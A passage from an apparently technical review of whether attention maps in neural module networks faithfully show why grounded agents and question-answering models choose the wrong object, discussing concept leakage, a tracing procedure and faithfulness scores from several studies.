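| Mascharka and colleagues | Sigmoid map | 196 or 784 | Feature grids in the last steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Stack of maps | One per cell in each map | Text vectors |
| Liu and colleagues | Feature grid | 51,200 | The message itself |

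### Information in the small weights

Even a network that passes only maps can pass more than a location. Take two maps with the same peak:

| | Yellow circle | Red square | Blue cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Maps A and B look alike as colored overlays, and both seem to mean "the yellow circle". But a parent module that subtracts the third weight from the second and multiplies by 50 gets 1 for map A and −1 for map B. It could use that difference as a signal for anything, such as whether to push or pull. If a parent can distinguish just two levels of weight in each of 20 background cells, one map can carry about a million different messages, far more than the 48 combinations of shape, color and size in gSCAN.

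Reusing modules discourages private codes of this kind, because each module has to work with many different parents and children. Kuo and colleagues got lower scores when modules also passed vectors, which fits that explanation. Mascharka and colleagues' first network put small weights on empty background. They suspected that training never corrected this because the later modules could ignore it, so they added a penalty on the total weight in the maps. Most of the background weight disappeared, and accuracy went from 98.7 to 98.5 percent. The network evidently didn't need those weights, although this doesn't rule out a code in the weights on objects.

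### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly in concept bottleneck models. Such a model scores an image for a list of named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts a label, such as a bird's species, from the scores alone. The scores are supposed to explain the label because the label depends on nothing else. Leakage occurs when the scores contain information beyond the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as surplus accuracy, which is how far the model outperforms the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts.

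Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then predicted from these two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer for both concepts was always no, and a predictor that knew only the true answers would be right 50 percent of the time. The second network was right 69 percent of the time.

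The first network was not trained to encode whether a digit was odd or even, since its training ended before the second task began. Its scores still contained this information because each score depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between, say, 4s and other digits, and that distance reflects the image's general appearance. The small weights in an attention map depend on the features in a similar way. A cell with a weight of 0.06 has different features from one with a weight of 0.04, and a later module may be able to use that difference.

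Module networks usually train all their parts together, which rewards the early parts for encoding extra information that helps the later ones. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with a label that depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive. Their model had concept scores for only two of the quantities. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A network that received the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, while the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded information about the third quantity.

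Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where $C$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}$ is the model's score for it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Applied to attention maps, a map leaks if it contains more information about the correct action than the true location of the referent does. Parisini and colleagues identify weak supervision of the concepts as one of the main causes. In their example, the label was positive if at least one of two concepts was present. With very little weight on learning the concepts themselves, the score for one concept became a strong predictor of both the label and the other concept. The network of Kuo and colleagues gets no supervision of its maps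 at all, so on this point it is worse off than any of these models. On the other hand, a concept bottleneck model has one fixed final stage that can adapt to its peculiarities, whereas a word module has many parents.

Leakage can be large. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They added a penalty on this other information. In one set of computer-generated scenes, the listed concepts were weak clues to an object's shape, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model predicted the shape with 100 percent accuracy. With the strongest penalty, the measured leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell to 30.1 percent.

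Some designs do seem to avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that retrains models on concept labels shuffled among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so accuracy that remains after shuffling is a sign of leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of it, while an older type leaked strongly because its final stage used information about the label from continuous scores.

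*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is harmless and even necessary. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and without leakage a model that relies on an incomplete list is less accurate. On a bird-identification task with an incomplete list, a model with 22 concept scores and 500 extra unlabeled values reached 73.3 percent accuracy, against 47.6 percent for a model designed not to leak. The two models used the concepts in much the same way. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the first model's five most important inputs were also among the second model's top five, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the second model.

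This defense applies only partly to attention maps. Espinosa Zarlenga's harmless leakage requires a representation with one part for the concept and a separate part for everything else. A map has no such division, since its peak and its small weights belong to the same grid. He also accepts that users of a leaky model get only a partial explanation. That may be enough for someone who wants to correct a concept, but it may not show someone tracing a wrong-object error whether the mistake passed through the highlighted object.

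A low leakage score is not always reassuring either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of concept model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523 for task leakage, and an energy-based one scored only 0.0017. The energy-based model scored low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores hold no hidden information about the task.

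### What the highlighted cells contain

A map without hidden codes could also mislead if the next module gets its information about objects from somewhere else. One reason is that a cell's features can describe other cells too.

Kuo and colleagues compute their features with filters 7 cells wide, which reach three cells in every direction from their center. Suppose their network adds three empty cells on every side so that the grid keeps its size, as the network in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* does for its own 7-wide filters. A filter centered on any of the four central cells then covers the whole 6 by 6 grid, while one centered on a corner covers 16 cells. Averaged over all positions, a filter covers 25 of the 36 cells. A second layer of such filters would extend the coverage to the whole grid from every cell.

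Even if the "yellow" module puts all its weight on the yellow circle's cell, that cell's features may also describe a red square three cells away. This mixing can be useful, because judging relative size is easier when a cell has information about the objects around it. But it also means that a weight of zero removes a cell's features without necessarily removing its object from the computation. The CLEVR networks have the same weakness because their features come from ResNet-101, an image network with many layers of filters, each of which widens the area that a cell describes.

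Multiplying by the weights does guarantee something. In the network of Hu and colleagues, the answer module computes

$$y = W_1^T\left(W_2\sum(a \odot x) \odot W_3c\right)$$

so a cell with zero weight contributes nothing directly. The other cells contribute in proportion to their weight times the size of their features. A cell with a weight of 0.1 can therefore count as much as one with 0.9 if its features are nine times as large. Mascharka and colleagues' Same module is more exact, since it takes the features of only the highest-weighted cell. If two objects have weights of 0.91 and 0.90, the map seems to show both, but the module compares the other objects with just one of them.

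Because the network of Kuo and colleagues has memory, its current attention map also may not show what is guiding the agent's current action. The root module chooses each action from its hidden state, which contains traces of earlier steps. It could identify the target at the first step, store something equivalent to "three cells east", and follow that plan while its later maps shift to other places. If the first map was wrong and later ones are right, the agent may still be heading for the wrong object. A single map taken at the moment of an error can therefore suggest that the agent is pursuing the wrong object when it is pursuing the right one, or the reverse, so the maps from earlier steps are at least as important.

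### Two objects that match

What counts as "highlighted" depends on how the network turns scores into weights. Adding the same number $k$ to every score leaves a softmax map unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+k}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A softmax map can have clear peaks even when nothing in the scene matches well. For instance, scores of −2, −2 and −6 give the same map as scores of 2, 2 and −2, with a weight of about 0.5 on each of the first two cells.

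In a softmax map, a weight of 0.5 usually means that the cell is one of two equally good candidates, whereas in a sigmoid map it means that the cell's score was 0. That score favors neither a match nor a mismatch, regardless of the other cells. When a phrase should pick out a single object, two softmax weights of 0.5 show that the module has not singled one out, so a later computation determines which object the agent approaches.

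The choice between softmax and sigmoid also affects what later modules can do. The And module takes the minimum of two maps, which works poorly with softmax. Suppose one map gives 0.1 to each of the ten cells to the right of a sphere, and another gives 1 to the only red object in the scene. If that object is to the right of the sphere, it satisfies both conditions, but its combined weight is only 0.1. With sigmoid, both maps can give it a weight near 1, so their minimum can also be near 1.

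### Whether a module does its named job

A module's name comes from the parse or the program, and training on final answers evaluates only the whole chain of modules. If the modules can learn any operation, every module could highlight the opposite of what its name suggests. The "cube" module would mark everything except cubes, and each parent module would account for the inversion in its input. This network would give the same answers as a normal one and have the same training loss, so nothing in the data would favor the normal version.

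Some designs rule this out. With inverted weights $1-a$ and $1-b$, a hand-written And returns

$$\min(1-a,\ 1-b) = 1-\max(a,b)$$

which is the inverted map for "or". A phrase such as "red things that are also cubes" would then produce the wrong objects, and training would correct the inversion. Multiplying features by weights has a similar effect. If "cube" erased the cubes' features, the "red" module could no longer see their color, unless neighboring cells also contained it.

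IEP-Ref has neither safeguard, because its modules learn And and Or from data and never multiply features by a map. Liu and colleagues observed something close to the imagined case in its Unique module, whose output often appeared to mark everything except the object it should have passed on.

Liu and colleagues also point to a mismatch in question answering, where networks learn to produce words but people judge them by their maps. When the task is to find an object, researchers can train the final map directly. Hu and colleagues did this with a loss that rewards putting all of the last map's weight on the correct location, though earlier maps still get only indirect feedback.

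Reusing a module across questions ties it to its word only to the extent that the training data vary. Mascharka and colleagues trained their network on a version of CLEVR in which cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The network answered 98.8 percent of questions correctly on new scenes with the same color rules, but only 75.4 percent when the two shapes swapped colors. It identified 90 percent of shapes in familiar colors but 22 percent in unfamiliar ones.

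The maps show that the error came from the "cube" module, which missed a cyan cube and put some weight on a brown cylinder. It had learned something closer to "cube in one of the usual colors for cubes", which is indistinguishable from the real meaning on the training scenes. The "brown" module found brown objects of every shape, including cylinders. After further training on 3,000 images with the swapped colors, the network identified 81 percent of the shapes that had been unfamiliar. Two modules with the same architecture can therefore differ in reliability, depending on which combinations of shape and color the training data contained.

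### Words with no place to highlight

Some words refer to nothing in the scene, so their modules have no correct map to produce. Mascharka and colleagues give the example of "What object is the man sitting on?", where "sitting" corresponds to no clear region of the image. For "what color" or "what shape", their network switches from attention maps to feature grids, and a person can see that the maps have stopped.

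Kuo and colleagues make no such exception. In "push the small circle while spinning", both the verb and the adverb have modules, and only the root's hidden state determines the actions. At least one of them must be below the root, where it can influence the agent only through the map it passes up. The network follows nearly all ordinary commands, which combine different verbs with different adverbs, so some of its maps must carry information about what to do or how to do it.

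A map for "while spinning" might highlight the cell that the agent should face next, or it might be a pattern that only the parent module can decode. In either case, reading its brightest cell as the referent would be a mistake. The map for "the small circle" has less need to encode anything besides a location. To push the circle, the agent needs to know where it is and how heavy it is, and the features in the highlighted cell can supply the weight.

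## Tracing a wrong-object error through the maps

Kuo and colleagues write that if an agent picks up the wrong object because the words for the intended object attend to the wrong part of the scene, "this error will be evident from the attention maps". They care about this because when a robot harms someone, people should be able to find out why, so that they can assign financial and legal liability.

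The claim covers only wrong choices that come from misplaced attention, and for those it is close to true by definition. But an agent can also reach the wrong object because of a bad parse, a wrong turn or something stored in a hidden state, and someone investigating a failure doesn't know in advance which cause was responsible.

### From the parse to the action

The claim can be turned into a procedure:

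1. Check the parse. Each adjective should modify the right noun, and no word should be missing.
2. For each module, write down which objects its map should mark, given its place in the tree. If "small" comes before "yellow", the "small" map should rank circles of every color.
3. Follow the maps from the leaves to the root and find the first one that departs from this list. Later modules work from its output, so their maps may be wrong only as a consequence.
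4. Compare the agent's actions with the last map for the phrase, and look at the maps from earlier time steps too, since the modules have memory.

The result is a suspect, which an experimenter can then test by replacing the map and running the network again. Most patterns have a likely source and at least one rival explanation:

| Pattern | Likely source | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parse | The parser | The sentence is ambiguous |
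| Wrong noun map | The noun module | Poor image features, or influence from other words |
| Right noun map, wrong adjective map | The adjective module | Small stray weights in the noun map |
| Right maps, wrong action | The route, or the way the agent moves or handles the object | The action doesn't depend on the maps |
| Wrong map, right action | A later module that compensates | The action doesn't depend on the map, or the agent was lucky |

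### A failed command with numbers

An agent receives the command "pull the small green square" in an invented scene with four objects: green squares of sizes 2 and 4, a red square of size 3, and a green circle of size 1. The phrase refers to the green square of size 2, but the agent goes to the circle and pulls it instead.

The parse is correct, with "square" passing its map to "small" and "small" passing its map to "green". Suppose that "small" multiplies an object's weight by 64 for size 1, 16 for size 2, 4 for size 3 and 1 for size 4, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. "Green" removes everything that isn't green and rescales again. The maps, rounded to two decimals, are:

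| Module | Green square, size 2 | Green square, size 4 | Red square, size 3 | Green circle, size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "small" | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| "green" | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.56 |

The error starts in the "square" module, which left a weight of 0.10 on the circle. The "small" module worked correctly, because the circle was the smallest object it received. Someone who glanced at these maps as colored overlays would probably blame "small", because its map is the first to peak on the wrong object, while the "square" map shows three bright squares and a faint spot. If "square" had given each square one-third and the circle nothing, the other two modules would have put 0.94 on the correct square. In this scene, any weight above about 0.08 on the circle in the "square" map is enough to lead the agent to the wrong object.

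The third step of the procedure must therefore compare a module's map both with the objects it should mark and with what the module should return for the input it actually received. The map for "small" doesn't match the objects it should mark, but it is the correct output for the input that module received.

Even without the maps, the wrong object suggests where the error arose. If the agent had pulled the larger green square, the first module to check would be "small", and if it had pulled the red one, "green". It pulled a circle, which suggests a problem with "square". The maps can show whether "square" failed to exclude the circle or a later module restored attention to it.

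### Errors in the parse

Kuo and colleagues point out that a parser error is directly visible in the network's structure. A person still has to know which parse is right and separate the parser's mistakes from the modules' mistakes.

In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) gave module networks the correct programs to separate parsing errors from module errors. Their benchmark combines familiar parts of CLEVR questions in new ways, for example by asking for the number of "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object". One of their networks, whose modules exchange vectors, answered 71.3 percent of these questions correctly with predicted programs and 94.4 percent with the correct ones, according to *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020). The correct programs therefore eliminated about four-fifths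 of its errors. This diagnosis needed no attention maps. An older design, whose modules exchange full grids of features, often failed even with correct programs, so the modules can still cause errors when the parse is correct.

Some apparent parse errors are legitimate readings. One type of CLOSURE question asks whether there is a sphere to the left of "the cyan object that is the same size as purple cube". The last clause could describe the cyan object or the sphere, but the benchmark accepted only the first reading. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* changed the scoring of these questions to allow either reading, as long as a model used the same one throughout.

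### Errors in one module

The clearest example from Kuo and colleagues is the half-trained network whose "small" map picked out the smaller cylinders but ranked them in the wrong order. The "cylinder" map was already usable, so by the procedure above the first error is in the "small" map, although the network had partly learned the word. Kuo and colleagues do not report what the agent did with this map, so the example shows an error in the map but not whether it led to a wrong action.

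Mascharka and colleagues have a better-supported case, the "cube" module that missed a cyan cube because all the cubes in its training data had other colors. One picture could be a fluke. But they also measured how often the network identified an object's shape or color correctly, using 1,000 newly generated images:

| | Shape, familiar colors | Shape, swapped colors | Color, familiar shapes | Color, swapped shapes |
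|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| After further training | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Before further training, swapping the colors lowered the probability of identifying the shape by 0.68 and the probability of identifying the color by only 0.07, which fits the maps of the "cube" and "brown" modules.

The difference probably arose because color was a good shortcut for shape in the training data. A brown object there could be a cube or a sphere but never a cylinder, so a module could partly rely on color to tell cubes from cylinders. Shape was a weaker guide to color, since a cube could be any of four colors.

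The second row of the table tests the diagnosis that the shape modules learned the wrong rule from a narrow range of colors. If they did, training on a wider range should repair them, and it did. But shape identification in the familiar colors fell from 0.90 to 0.77. This decline is harder to see in the answers, because accuracy on questions about those scenes fell only from 98.8 to 96.9 percent.

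Maps can show where an error began, but finding its cause takes other evidence. In Sikarwar and colleagues' small pointing task, the transformer did unexpectedly badly on "green square", a phrase they had left out of training. It handled "red circle", which seemed harder because red circles never appeared in the training scenes. They suspected that the network had learned that green squares are never the answer, since it had seen them only as distractors. When they removed about three-quarters of those distractors and retrained the network, the errors on "green square" disappeared. A map could have shown that the network avoided the green square, but it took retraining to connect this to the distractors.

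### Errors that begin outside the module

The first wrong map sometimes comes from a module that works correctly but is limited by a coarse grid. Mascharka and colleagues had their network attend to the region behind a blue rubber object and in front of a large cyan cylinder, a narrow strip that contained one object. On a 14-by-14 grid, the map covered the strip only coarsely, and the network identified the object as a sphere when it was a cylinder. On a 28-by-28 grid, where each cell covers a quarter of the area, the map separated the object from its neighbors and the network answered correctly.

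The finer grid also reduced the error rate over the whole test set, from 1.5 to 0.9 percent, which is better evidence than the single picture. Accuracy improved most on counting questions, from 96.5 to 97.6 percent, as one would expect if the coarse grid had been merging neighboring objects. However, the finer features come from an earlier layer of the image network, so they may differ from the coarse ones in more than resolution.

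ReaSCAN, the grid-world benchmark with relative clauses, had a similar problem in its input. Its boxes can surround other objects, and when an object sat in the top left corner of a box, the benchmark encoded that cell as the sum of the two objects' feature vectors. If the sum contains "red" and "blue", no network can determine which object is red. After Sikarwar and colleagues gave boxes their own slots for color and size, accuracy rose from 72.7 to 86.0 percent in the test that combines "inside of" with "same size as". In a module network, this fault would have shown up as a wrong "red" map.

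An error in a map can also come from how the words are represented. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, studied a network that judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. Its module for finding llamas selected none of the llamas in the picture. The module received a representation of "llamas" that a language model had computed from the whole sentence, which also contained "eating". This presumably restricted the search to llamas that were eating, and there were none. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the influence of the other words, the module found the llamas.

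### Right answers with wrong maps

The same network also gave correct answers when its intermediate outputs did not show how it reached them. To check "All the dogs are black", it should find all the dogs, filter for the black ones and compare the two counts. In one example the network correctly answered "false", but the module that should have found every dog missed one. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the module combining finding and filtering in one step. In another example the module's output was meaningless for most of the regions it scored, but the counting module still returned the correct number, three. The counting module also received the visual features of the regions, so it could do some of the finding itself.

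Merged steps make errors harder to trace because the procedure assumes that each operation happens in the module named after it. If the "dogs" module sometimes finds only black dogs, a dog missing from its map could mean that the network failed to recognize the animal or that it filtered it out too early. The first wrong map then doesn't reliably show which module needs repair.

The modules available to a network affect how often this happens. *Latent Compositional Representations* introduces GLT, a system that works out its own tree for each question and gives every phrase a weight for each object. GLT has separate modules for intersections and unions, and one powerful general-purpose module for everything else. When the intersection and union modules were removed, accuracy hardly changed on CLEVR but dropped from 96.1 to 91.8 percent on CLOSURE, with large differences between runs. The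 general module had taken over the missing operations, which made the system harder to interpret because a wrong output from that module could now come from any of several operations.

### The right object and the wrong route

On gSCAN, an agent can fail by choosing the wrong object or by failing to reach the right one. In *Think before you act*, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020) built a network in which the two errors can be scored separately, because it predicts which of the 36 cells contains the target before it produces actions. Unlike the network of Kuo and colleagues, it learns from examples that include the target's location.

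In the full version, the network uses its location scores to weight the scene before it plans a route. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt also tested a version without this link, which predicts a location but does not pass the prediction on to the part that produces the actions. For one of their two designs, the average results over five runs, in percent, were:

| Test | Target correct, with link | All actions correct, with link | Target correct, no link | All actions correct, no link |
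|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Yellow squares | 95.4 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Red squares | 90.2 | 79.8 | 65.3 | 19.2 |
| Relative size | 71.3 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 45.0 |

On ordinary commands, the linked network always predicted the right cell, so its failures, 6.1 percent of the total, all came after the prediction. On relative size, it predicted the wrong cell for more than a quarter of the commands. It seems to have had trouble with the word "small". The network carried out 58 to 70 percent of the commands that also named a color, such as "the small yellow circle", but only 42 percent of those with just "the small circle". When the command names a color, the scene contains only two circles of that color, so an agent that ignored size would pick the right one half the time.

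A correct location somewhere in a network does not show that the agent was going there. On red squares, the network without the link predicted the right cell for 65.3 percent of the commands but got only 19.2 percent of the action sequences right. For at least 46 percent of the commands, it therefore had the right location and the wrong actions. The part that produced the actions never received the prediction, so it may well have been heading for another object rather than navigating poorly.

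The reverse also occurred. For comparison, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt trained the standard network of Ruis and colleagues to locate the target by a simpler method, which adds up the attention on each cell over all the agent's steps. On red squares, the cell with the highest total was the right one for 5.0 percent of the commands, but the agent carried out 11.7 percent perfectly. So in at least 6.7 percent of the commands, the agent acted correctly while most of its attention was elsewhere. This is the last pattern in the diagnostic table, and it is unlikely to be luck, because the whole action sequence has to match.

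The agent's final position is not a reliable substitute for an attention map. In the test with a new direction, Qiu and colleagues found that their agent ended in the target's column for 32.9 percent of the commands and in its row for 45.3 percent, but never in both. Its final positions alone would imply that it always chose the wrong place, but pictures of its attention suggest that it often located the target. With commands to push or pull, as Sikarwar and colleagues point out, the agent may finish far from the object's starting position even when it has done everything correctly.

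A stronger test is to give the model the right target and see whether the failure goes away. When Sikarwar and colleagues did this, the failures on new directions and adverbs hardly changed, so they must arise after the model chooses an object. We can learn little from this experiment about yellow squares, red squares or relative size, because the transformer already scored at least 99.8 percent on them without being given the target.

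Robots that handle real objects also fail in both ways. *FIT-MAC* (2026) describes one robot that grasped the bowl next to the wrong container and another that chose the right bowl but couldn't grip it. In *Labference* (2026), a system selected the right laboratory weight in all ten trials but completed only eight of them.

### How often each fault occurs

These diagnoses are selected examples, with no count of how often the first wrong map caused the wrong action. Kuo and colleagues show maps for two commands, one where the network resolves the phrase correctly and one where it is still being trained. Their claim is about a fully trained network choosing the wrong object, and neither example shows that. Mascharka and colleagues also scored their maps for precision and recall, but those scores describe maps in general, not the maps behind wrong answers.

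Ruis and colleagues measured attention in failed commands, using a network without word modules. They averaged the attention over all the agent's steps and checked whether the target had received the most. It had in 0.08 percent of the failures on yellow squares, 4 percent on relative size and 47 percent on red squares. They took the figures for yellow and red squares as clear evidence that the agent had failed to identify the target. Sikarwar and colleagues object that the red-square figure hardly supports this, because the agent attended to the correct object in about half of its errors. The objection seems right to the extent that attention shows what the agent was aiming for, which is uncertain. Averaging over steps adds to the uncertainty, since an agent could set off toward the wrong object and attend to the right one later.

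The classifier that Sikarwar and colleagues trained on their transformer's internal features shows more clearly that losing track of the target is associated with failing the command. On ReaSCAN's yellow squares, the classifier was wrong for only 3.6 percent of all commands but 89.5 percent of those the transformer failed. These figures still don't trace the fault to any particular word.

The nearest thing to a count of sources comes from GLT. Its developers took 25 errors on CLEVR and 25 on CLOSURE and sorted them by hand:

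| Source of the error | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing or comparing objects | 25 | 15 |
| A module performing the wrong operation | 0 | 1 |
| The tree for the question | 0 | 9 |

Most of the errors in the first row were visual, such as matching the word "rubber" to a metal object. Some of the tree errors came from questions with two readings. In others, the system mixed two trees because it did not settle on one place to divide a phrase like "same color as the cube."

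The mix of error sources clearly depends on the test. Familiar types of question produced no tree errors in the sample, but new types produced nine out of 25. With so few cases, the true share on CLOSURE could be from about 20 to 55 percent. The mix probably depends on the operation too. *Meta Module Network for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2019) compared each step of a module network with the output of a symbolic program. Steps relating one object to another were right only 44 percent of the time and steps querying a property 60 percent, the two lowest results. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a phrase like "the cup left of the plate" deserves more suspicion than "the red cup". But a step that is often wrong need not be the one that caused a given failure, and neither analysis corrected the suspect step to see whether the answer changed.

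## Maps scored against the correct objects

Measuring how often maps are right requires a large set of phrases with known referents, rather than hand-picked errors, and a rule for deciding when a map counts as correct. Three teams have scored module networks this way. Their results range from nearly perfect to very poor, partly because they used different rules.

### The center of a highlighted region

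Mascharka and colleagues generated 1,000 new CLEVR images with 10,000 questions and scored the maps of the filtering modules, such as "large" or "metal", at each step of a question. CLEVR's software can supply the exact outline of every object. They computed the center of mass of each highlighted region (the average position of its attention weight) and checked whether it fell on an object the module should have marked. Precision is the share of highlighted regions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the map highlights.

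| Version of the network | Recall | Precision | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.41 | 98.7% |
| With a penalty on total weight | 0.92 | 0.90 | 98.5% |
| With the penalty and a finer grid | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.1% |

The original network answered nearly every question correctly even though more than half of the regions it highlighted were wrong. The penalty more than doubled the precision, while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how precise a network's maps are.

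The low precision is less of a problem for tracing wrong-object errors, because nearly all the stray attention fell on empty background. When Mascharka and colleagues counted only regions on objects, the original network's precision was 0.95. Out of 100 highlighted regions, about 41 were on the right object, 2 on a wrong object and 57 on empty background. The background highlights still made the maps confusing to look at.

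Recall also improved with the penalty, which is less obvious because the penalty only discourages attention weight. One possible reason is that, without the penalty, faint background weight next to an object became part of its region and pulled the center of mass off the object.

Scoring a map by its center of mass can pass an imprecise map and fail an accurate one. A map that covers an object and all its neighbors evenly can pass because its center falls on the right object. If two correct objects stand close together, a map that marks both can fail because the marked areas may merge into one region whose center falls in the gap between them. The scores cover only the filtering modules. For the modules that handle relations and shared properties, Mascharka and colleagues show individual maps, such as one that highlights everything to the right of a purple cylinder.

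### A mask for every step

Liu and colleagues used a stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), which compares the whole region the network marks with the whole object. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 of them plus 100 pixels elsewhere. The overlap is 900 pixels and the combined area is 1,100, so the IoU is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

CLEVR-Ref+, a dataset of referring expressions, has a correct mask for each step of an expression's program as well as for the final answer. For "the green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere", the program finds the brown sphere, then the area to its left, then the green cylinders there. The software that generated the scene can follow the same steps and draw a mask of the correct objects after each one.

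IEP-Ref has no attention maps to score, so the masks that its Segment module produced at each step were scored instead. Segment was trained only on the last module's output. When the network received correct programs, the final masks had an average IoU of 0.816. The average was 0.928 for plain descriptions like "the big blue sphere", 0.895 for expressions with one spatial relation, and 0.647 for expressions like "the things that have the same size as the red sphere".

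The masks for the intermediate steps were also mostly good, except those from the Unique module. This module is used when a phrase should pick out one object, such as "the brown sphere" in the longer expression, and it only passes that object on. IoU dropped by an average of 0.66 after each Unique module, then rose sharply after the next module, which always handles a spatial relation or a shared property.

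This recovery shows that Unique's output still contains the sphere's location in some form. In IEP-Ref, a relation module receives only the output of the module before it, without a fresh copy of the image features, so it could not otherwise correctly mark the area to the left of the sphere. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network uses Unique to prepare its features for the relation that follows. Unique tends, though far from consistently, to mark everything except the right object. This may explain much of the drop, because a perfectly reversed mask would have an IoU of 0 even though it specifies the object exactly.

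An intermediate state can therefore be useful to the network but unreadable to a person. Someone looking for the first wrong mask would often stop at the Unique module, even when the network resolved the expression correctly. Comparing a suspicious output with the same module's output when the network succeeds helps avoid this mistake. If Unique's output looks reversed there too, the error is probably elsewhere.

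Segment is itself a trained network with several layers, so a good mask shows that the features contain enough information to locate an object, not that the next module relies on that information. Liu and colleagues describe their results as the first direct, quantitative proof that neural modules behave as intended. The results support this claim for most modules, but the Unique module in the same network is a clear counterexample.

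### Phrases that refer to nothing

People also ask for things that aren't there. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 expressions with no referent, such as a request for the red sphere in a scene without spheres. Every training expression had at least one referent, so the correct mask was never empty during training.

IoU doesn't work here, because a single marked pixel gives a score of 0, so the measure used is the number of marked pixels. In images of 320 by 320 pixels, IEP-Ref marked no pixels in just over a quarter of the cases and at most 8 in just over a third.

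They present this as a success, and it is impressive that the network ever produced an empty mask without having learned to. But in nearly two-thirds of the cases, the network marked more than 8 pixels. A robot that acted on those masks could reach for an object nobody had asked for. The pixel counts don't show what the network marked, so some of these masks may be specks too small to mislead anyone.

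### Module-wise faithfulness in photographs

Subramanian and colleagues asked the same question about photographs and got much worse results. Their sentences and pairs of photographs came from the NLVR2 dataset. An object detector proposed 36 boxes per image, and each module gave every box a probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities served as an attention map, with boxes instead of grid cells. The networks received correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the results.

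Experts drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples. The team then measured what they call module-wise faithfulness, which is how closely each module's output matches what its name promises:

1. A proposed box matches a drawn box if their IoU is above 0.5.
2. A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5.
3. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a drawn box.
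4. Recall is the share of drawn boxes that match a selected box.
5. The F1 score combines the two: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

For example, suppose a picture has three dogs and *find[dogs]* selects four boxes. Two of them fit the same dog, one fits another dog, and one contains a bush. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.71. The reported scores are averages over the examples. Even a perfect network could reach only 0.89, because the detector proposed no suitable box for some of the drawn boxes.

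| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Light counting module | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Light counting, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Light counting, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Light counting, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
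| Best possible with the proposed boxes | – | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The most accurate of these networks was also the least faithful. The first network in the table was almost exactly as accurate as a similar model without modules, which reached 71.7 percent, but most of the network's intermediate outputs were wrong.

A precision and recall of 0.39 can go with an F1 of 0.11 when different examples fail in opposite ways. For example, a module that selects every box in one picture might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. If it selects only one of ten correct boxes in the next picture, its recall is 0.1 and its precision is 1. Precision and recall then both average 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18 in each picture.

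Subramanian and colleagues also report what happens under other ways of scoring:

| Scoring method | Flexible counting module | Both remedies | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All examples pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over each use of a module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, near misses forgiven | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The two networks rank in the same order throughout, but the gap between them varies a lot. The last row is probably the most relevant to wrong-object errors, because it doesn't penalize a module for selecting a box that overlaps a correct one too loosely to count as a match. With this change, the best network's precision rises from 0.42 to 0.71, so many of its apparent mistakes were badly fitting boxes around the right object. A substantial share of the selected boxes still have nothing correct in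 them.

### How *find* absorbs the work of *filter*

Some of the low scores come from modules that do each other's jobs. To count the black dogs in a picture, the program is *count(filter[black](find[dogs]))*. Suppose there are three dogs, two of them black:

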